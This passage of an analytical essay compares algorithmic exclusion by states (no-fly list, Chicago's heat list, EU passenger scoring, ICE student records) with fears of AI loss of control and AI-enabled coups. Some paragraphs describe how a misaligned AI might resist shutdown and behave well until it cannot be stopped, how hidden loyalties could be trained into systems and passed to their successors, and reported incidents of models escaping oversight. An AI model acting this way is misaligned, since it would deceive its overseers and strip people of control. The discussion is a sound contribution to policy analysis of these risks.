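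Ibrahim sued in January 2006. The government repeatedly argued that she had no right to bring the case. It also promised not to rely on evidence it had withheld as secret, then asked the court to dismiss the case because it could not defend itself properly without that evidence. In 2014 the court ordered the government to correct the error in every watchlist and database and to certify that it had done so. Ibrahim still did not get a visa, even though the government conceded that she was no threat to national security.

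The law was still in force, since Congress had required a "timely and fair" process for travellers wrongly identified as threats. But it was useless to Ibrahim, who asked for a correction and waited about a year for a letter saying that officials had changed her records if a change was warranted. The law also left officials free to write their own standard for listing people, "reasonable suspicion", and the court accepted that the executive could depart from it "even if the exception is cloaked in state secrets". The case comes closest to Agamben here, because a judge allowed the executive to make secret exceptions to its own rule. The same judge insisted, however, that courts could step in once a listing had caused someone concrete harm.

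Ibrahim's case was relatively easy because the government admitted its mistake. Thirteen Americans challenged the system without such an admission in *Latif et al v. United States Department of Justice et al* (2014), in the US District Court for the District of Oregon. Ayman Latif, a Marine Corps veteran stranded in Egypt, lost disability benefits of $899 a month because he could not fly home for medical evaluations. Another plaintiff, Raymond Knaeble, took twelve days to get home from Colombia by way of Panama and Mexico.

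The government would neither confirm nor deny that any of the plaintiffs was on the list. If they went to an appeals court, the judges would see government evidence that the plaintiffs could not see. The Oregon court called the procedures "wholly ineffective" and held them unconstitutional, but left the government to design new ones. The procedures were a grey hole in Dyzenhaus's sense, though the court tried to strengthen the legal protection they offered.

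The plaintiffs had sued in June 2010, four years before this ruling. The government later took seven of them off the list, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In *Opinion and Order* (2016), the judge in the US District Court for the District of Oregon found that the revised procedures met most of the constitutional requirements in principle. The court's *Final Judgment* (2017) came seven years after the suit began.

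Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that FBI agents offered to help get him off the No Fly List if he informed on members of his mosque in Portland. He refused. He also alleged that the United Arab Emirates detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fikre v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* records that the government kept him on the list when it reconsidered his listing under the revised procedures. The government removed him in May 2016 and argued that this made his lawsuit moot.

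In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Fikre's case could continue despite his removal from the list, because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for similar conduct. The ruling came nearly eight years after his removal and did not decide whether the listing was lawful. If his allegations are true, officials used the secrecy of the list as leverage, which is a worse abuse than completing a form badly. None of the three judgments depended on machine learning. Officials nominated people for listing, and secrecy made the listings hard to challenge.

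### Chicago's heat list

Chicago's police list, another of McQuillan's examples, did use statistical prediction. In 2016, Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation published an evaluation of an early version, which named 426 people thought to be at high risk of involvement in gun violence. That version relied heavily on whether people had been arrested alongside others who later became homicide victims. The researchers compared those listed with similar people who were not, and separately examined the city's homicide trend.

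Being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, and the programme did not reduce homicides. But people on the list were nearly three times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers had used the list to find suspects. The list was meant to help prevent violence, so this would be a serious change of purpose.

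Only three of the 405 people killed in the following year had been on the list, so it missed more than 99% of the victims. But three deaths among the 426 people listed is roughly 47 times the rate for a city of about 2.7 million. The list did include people in unusual danger, but being on it did not protect them.

Later versions scored hundreds of thousands of people. The police shut the programme down in November 2019, more than six years after the version that RAND studied. In January 2020 the city's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable, that the police had trained officers poorly and that controls on sharing the data were inadequate. The models could also penalize people for arrests that had never led to a conviction.

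This is mainly a case of permissive law. An officer needs no special power to knock on someone's door or look more closely at a suspect, so the police could act on a score within their ordinary discretion. The law was also partly unusable, because people who did not know their scores could hardly contest them. No court ordered the programme to end. The Chicago case supports McQuillan's concern about prediction better than the no-fly list does, but it shows how much the police can do to people without suspending any law.

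### Airline passenger data and the EU's AI Act

European law on passenger records is a more direct test of Amoore's argument. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's passenger data law in 2017, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice as C-817/19. In June 2022 the court upheld the EU directive behind the Belgian law, but interpreted it narrowly. States could not routinely process data on every flight within the EU without a genuine terrorist threat, or keep every passenger's data for five years. A person also had to review each automated match. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had rejected the matches for at least five of every six people the systems identified.

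The directive requires states to assess passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention and review. It was also concerned that an opaque system could make it impossible to know why it had flagged a passenger, and so deny them an effective legal remedy.

The court had much the same worry about hidden reasoning that had helped convince McQuillan that data protection was futile, but it responded by restricting the technology. The ruling took about five years and did not end the scoring of passengers, and the law remains permissive in important respects. The ruling also leaves it somewhat unclear how the law treats a model that learns its criteria from data but cannot change them after people have approved it. Such a model does not keep learning in use, but a passenger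 may find it just as hard to understand.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a much larger gap. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems, including machine learning, used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. The exclusion does not cover a system that border guards or police also use for ordinary law enforcement, so whether the Act applies may depend largely on how a government describes the system's purpose.

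The exclusion is the clearest example of permissive law, because legislators debated it and wrote it down. It removes the Act's protections in advance, so a person affected by an excluded system has no remedy under the Act. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply. Even where the Act covers police and border systems, providers register high-risk ones in a non-public section of the EU database, which makes the law harder to use.

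### Foreign students' records in 2025

In spring 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a national crime database. A Department of Homeland Security official told a court that the search had produced roughly 6,400 matches. ICE then terminated the immigration records of thousands of students, many of whom had only a minor offence or a dismissed charge. Some stopped studying or working because they feared arrest.

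The students sued across the country, and dozens of judges ordered the government to restore their records. Existing regulations limited the grounds for ending a student's status, and a match in a crime database was not generally one of them. On 25 April, about three weeks after most of the terminations began, the government said it would restore the records while it wrote a new policy. In May a federal judge in California issued a nationwide injunction protecting students from arrest or loss of status on the same basis while the case continued.

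The officials had apparently broken a rule that was clear enough for judges to enforce within weeks, so this was ordinary illegality on a very large scale. The system described in court was a database search that used no machine learning. The remedy came quickly partly because universities noticed the changes and students found lawyers. After the government lost under the old rules, ICE issued a new policy that gave officials broader grounds for terminating records, including the revocation of a student's visa.

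## How this worry differs from fears of extinction and of AI-assisted power grabs

The travellers, patients and students in these cases faced officials using fairly simple software. Much of the political argument about AI in 2026 is instead about the danger that people will lose control of very capable systems, or that a few people will use such systems to seize power.

### Loss of control and AI-enabled coups

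An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The argument that AI poses such a risk starts from the fact that developers train a system rather than writing its aims line by line, and cannot yet reliably check what it will pursue in situations the training did not cover. Almost any ambitious aim is easier to reach with more money and computing power and no interruptions, so a system with the wrong aim would have a reason to stop people switching it off. If it were also better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, it might behave well until nobody could stop it.

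The step from aims to resistance is open to doubt, since a system trained to answer questions and finish small tasks may have no ambitious aim to protect. In a letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups pointed to recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. These incidents make the argument less speculative, though evading oversight for a while is very different from being impossible to stop.

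An AI-assisted coup does not require AI with aims of its own. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. AI that did these jobs as well as people would remove that check. The published summary names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that they could succeed even in established democracies.

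A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that armies and ministries later adopt, and those systems could pass it on when they help build their successors. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else could match.

Davidson and colleagues also consider leaders who take office lawfully and then dismantle the checks on their power. Such a leader can use a crisis, real or invented, to claim emergency powers, but those powers are of little use if nobody will enforce them. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, found this out when he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, 190 lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law, and Yoon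 gave way after about six hours. He had decided on an exception, as Schmitt's sovereign does, but it collapsed because he needed other people to carry it out. If he had sent an army of loyal machines instead, they might have cleared the chamber.

In Amoore's account, a border guard who sees a flag and takes the prescribed action is already a weak check of this kind, and an automated gate provides none.

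A coup could also lead to the loss of control that other people fear. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use humans to control it. This would make it much easier for a system with its own aims to take power instead.

### Five points of comparison

| | Algorithmic state of exception | Loss of control | AI-enabled coup |
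|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Officials and companies, often without a single decider | An AI system that people can no longer correct | A ruler, general or company chief, or a small group |
| Does anyone declare an emergency? | No, the exclusions are routine | Not necessarily, and perhaps too late | Sometimes, as a pretext |
| How capable must the AI be? | A simple scoring formula can be enough | Better than people at planning, hacking or persuasion | Better than top experts in fields that matter for seizing power |
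| Who is harmed first? | People with little power over officials, such as migrants, claimants and patients | Possibly everyone, though smaller failures may come first | Opponents, and officials who would refuse orders |
| What remedy follows? | Disclosure, hearings and courts, or for McQuillan people's councils | Safety research, outside testing and power to halt a model | AI that refuses unlawful orders, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access |

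The worries differ most in how capable the AI has to be. NarxCare, McQuillan's best example, is a regression with ten inputs. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Fear of AI's cyber abilities is already shaping policy. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities, and the US government began to intervene in the release of new models. Such progress strengthens McQuillan's argument less, because a cruder system can already cause someone to be refused a painkiller.

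The remedies can also work against each other. Someone who fears losing control of AI may want one strong authority that can inspect and halt every powerful model, but anyone planning a coup would have an obvious reason to seize that authority. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a commentary from MIRI, an institute that campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, welcomes a 2025 Senate bill under which nationalization was a possible way of "preventing or managing" superintelligence. Nationalization might make a reckless race between companies less likely, but it would also put the most capable systems under a head of state, one of the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most.

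### The charge of racial ranking

McQuillan rejects the idea behind both fears, artificial general intelligence, meaning software with the full breadth of human understanding. He holds that the concept is "inseparable from historical efforts to rationalize racial superiority". He points out that regression and correlation, on which machine learning draws, go back to the Victorian eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson. He expects a severe enough social crisis to bring racial hierarchy and machine learning together again. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, makes the historical argument at greater length, tracing the pursuit of general AI to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

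The history of statistics does not determine whether a powerful system would be dangerous. Researchers used regression, Galton's technique, to rebuild NarxCare's score when they tested it, so the technique can also help expose a bad score. The argument about losing control also does not depend on ranking minds on a single scale. A system that is excellent at breaking into computers and poor at everything else could still do enormous damage.

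McQuillan's challenge is stronger when it concerns whose deaths count. He takes from the philosopher Achille Mbembe the term "necropolitics", meaning state power that keeps some people alive and lets others die, and he cites British guidance early in the Covid-19 pandemic that gave patients with learning disabilities lower priority for ventilators. Such choices could go unnoticed if disaster is defined only by harm to humanity as a whole. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets the threshold for "civilizational devastation" at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. A catastrophe that killed one person in ten, some 800 million people, would not qualify unless it also caused such a fall in output. Bostrom does not say that such deaths matter little, but a government that set its priorities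 by a threshold like this could prevent devastation as defined while neglecting a great many people.

### Can talk of survival license surveillance?

A more practical objection comes from securitization theory, which McQuillan applied to people with bad scores. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). They distinguished attempted securitization from successful securitization, because the audience may not be persuaded that the threat justifies breaking the normal rules. Human extinction is about the largest possible threat to survival, so talk of it might justify almost anything.

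Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many beneficial balls and some mixed ones, but not yet a black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Banning the materials might be impossible, and in a large enough population somebody would want to use the bomb. He argues that states could then survive only with extremely effective policing that stopped people before they acted, and with stronger global governance to handle dangers between states.

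In his sketch of such policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software examines the recordings, and if it detects something suspicious it passes the feed to a human officer, who can send help or the police. This would apply pre-emption to everyone on earth, and it would have the same problem with false alarms that occurs at the border. If the software wrongly flagged one in a million of the world's eight billion people each day, it would produce about 8,000 false alarms.

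In Bostrom's defence, his argument is conditional. He does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he does not recommend building the system now. He warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a government builds the means of total control for a good purpose and a worse government inherits it. He thinks technical and institutional safeguards could reduce this danger.

The critics are right that the reasoning uses a threat to survival to justify measures that would otherwise be intolerable, and that a reader has to accept only one uncertain premise. But no government has issued the tags, so in Buzan and his colleagues' terms this is at most an attempt at securitization. The theory also deliberately leaves aside whether a threat is real, so if anyone really could build a bomb in a kitchen, calling the response "securitization" would not show that it was unnecessary.

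### The American proposals of 2026

Proposed laws give a better idea of how people act on talk of extinction. Senator Adam Schiff wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that he had been hearing for years about "the existential threat to humankind". He later introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Senator Bernie Sanders went further and unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

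*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared MONITOR with two rivals on 4 December. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials require limits on how fast a developer's models improve. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. None of the three has become law.

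These are ordinary bills that the legislature can amend or reject, unlike a sovereign's decree. The July version of FRONTIER, which Trahan has since revised, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use because of an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

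Agamben would not find this very reassuring, because Germany's Weimar constitution also limited emergency power. Article 48 obliged the president to withdraw emergency measures if parliament demanded it. Parliament did so in July 1930, when it voted down the government's budget decrees. President Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued new decrees. The FRONTIER summary mentions no cap on renewals, so a determined secretary could keep renewing an order by making new findings. However, the secretary would face a court that cannot be dissolved, and the orders would restrict a company's model, not a citizen's liberty.

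The threshold is a more serious weakness. FRONTIER's "catastrophic risk" begins at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, which is far below extinction. A low threshold lets officials act before a disaster becomes enormous, but it also means that fears of human extinction could help to pass a power that officials would use for much smaller dangers. SAFE has a timing problem, because its emergency power would take effect before most of the ordinary regime around it. Hashim and colleagues report that the secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

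The executive branch has acted without waiting for any of these bills. On 2 June an executive order set up a voluntary review of frontier models and stated that it created no mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans wrote to ask which legal authorities and criteria the department had used (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

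In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the liberal Center for American Progress argues that the executive branch now decides when companies may release new models, without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but points out that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. This would be a modest form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

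This came closer to an exception than anything else Washington did about AI in 2026. But the department used export controls, an existing legal instrument, so the episode looks more like permissive law stretched a long way and made hard to challenge by secrecy. The immediate reason was hacking and national security, rather than extinction. Those who spoke of existential risk that autumn, including Schiff and Americans for Responsible Innovation, were asking for binding statutes. Securitization theory can accommodate this, since national security is its original subject, but the episode gives little support to the narrower claim that talk of extinction licenses exceptional measures.

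### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Critics of existential risk warnings often make a different complaint, that dramatic predictions draw attention away from people AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The researchers then asked how worried they were about various risks.

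In large experiments, headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in any case. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about one danger means less about others.

Institutions do have some fixed resources, such as a parliamentary committee's sitting days, a foundation's budget and a newspaper's front page. Measuring participants' concern after they read headlines cannot show how a regulator divides its staff, or how years of such headlines would affect a research field. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is a small piece of evidence that the causes can help each other. The letter shows that the groups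 could agree on a demand, but not what else they might have done with the time.

The contents of the bills give the critics a better argument. FRONTIER's summary defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and NarxCare's regression would fall far below that threshold. A bill for frontier models will leave out small ones, and Congress could regulate risk scores separately. But these bills would not help the patient with a sick dog if Congress passed no other AI laws.

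### Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk

Some work on existential risk has moved much closer to McQuillan's concerns. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control without a coup or an AI revolt. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reasons to keep them healthy and fairly content, whatever its constitution requires. If AI does more of the work, the government needs its citizens less, and voting alone may not protect them. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial precedent.

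Each organization would have sensible reasons to go along with this. A firm that kept people in jobs AI did better would lose to competitors, and a state that did so might fall behind rivals. Changes in one area would also weaken resistance in another, since companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody planned it.

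The argument has a gap, because dependence on people has never guaranteed them decent treatment. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. Citizens who still controlled the police and the courts might also keep their share of what AI produced. But if people lost the power to withhold their labour, those without much money would lose one of the main ways they have won concessions. The union strike that Nathan Schneider raised against McQuillan depended on that power.

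The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws the connection with present harms more directly in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She distinguishes decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up and interact. Manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems, economic disruption and violations of rights could each weaken a society's ability to recover, until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. On this account, a regulator who deals with discriminatory scoring or mass surveillance may also be reducing existential risk. However, it is hard to say which harms accumulate, since societies have absorbed many injustices for centuries without collapsing. Kasirzadeh's scenario describes a possible path to collapse but does not show how likely it is.

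McQuillan could accept much of what Kulveit and colleagues argue. He uses the phrase "human disposability" for people whom a state no longer sees a reason to support, which is close to what they predict for nearly everyone. They also agree that a catastrophe can happen without a declared emergency or a villain. Even their practical aims can overlap, since a local assembly that blocks a data centre slows the development of frontier AI whether its members are worried about welfare claimants or superintelligence.

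They still disagree about who is in danger and why. Kulveit and colleagues write about humanity losing influence to machines. For McQuillan, the word "humanity" conceals that some people hold power over others and are using AI to keep it. He regards abandonment by the state as a catastrophe for the people abandoned, even if it never spreads to anyone else. They would therefore judge success differently. A state that stopped pharmacists from relying on NarxCare scores would end a real harm to patients in pain, but it would do almost nothing to keep governments and employers dependent on people.
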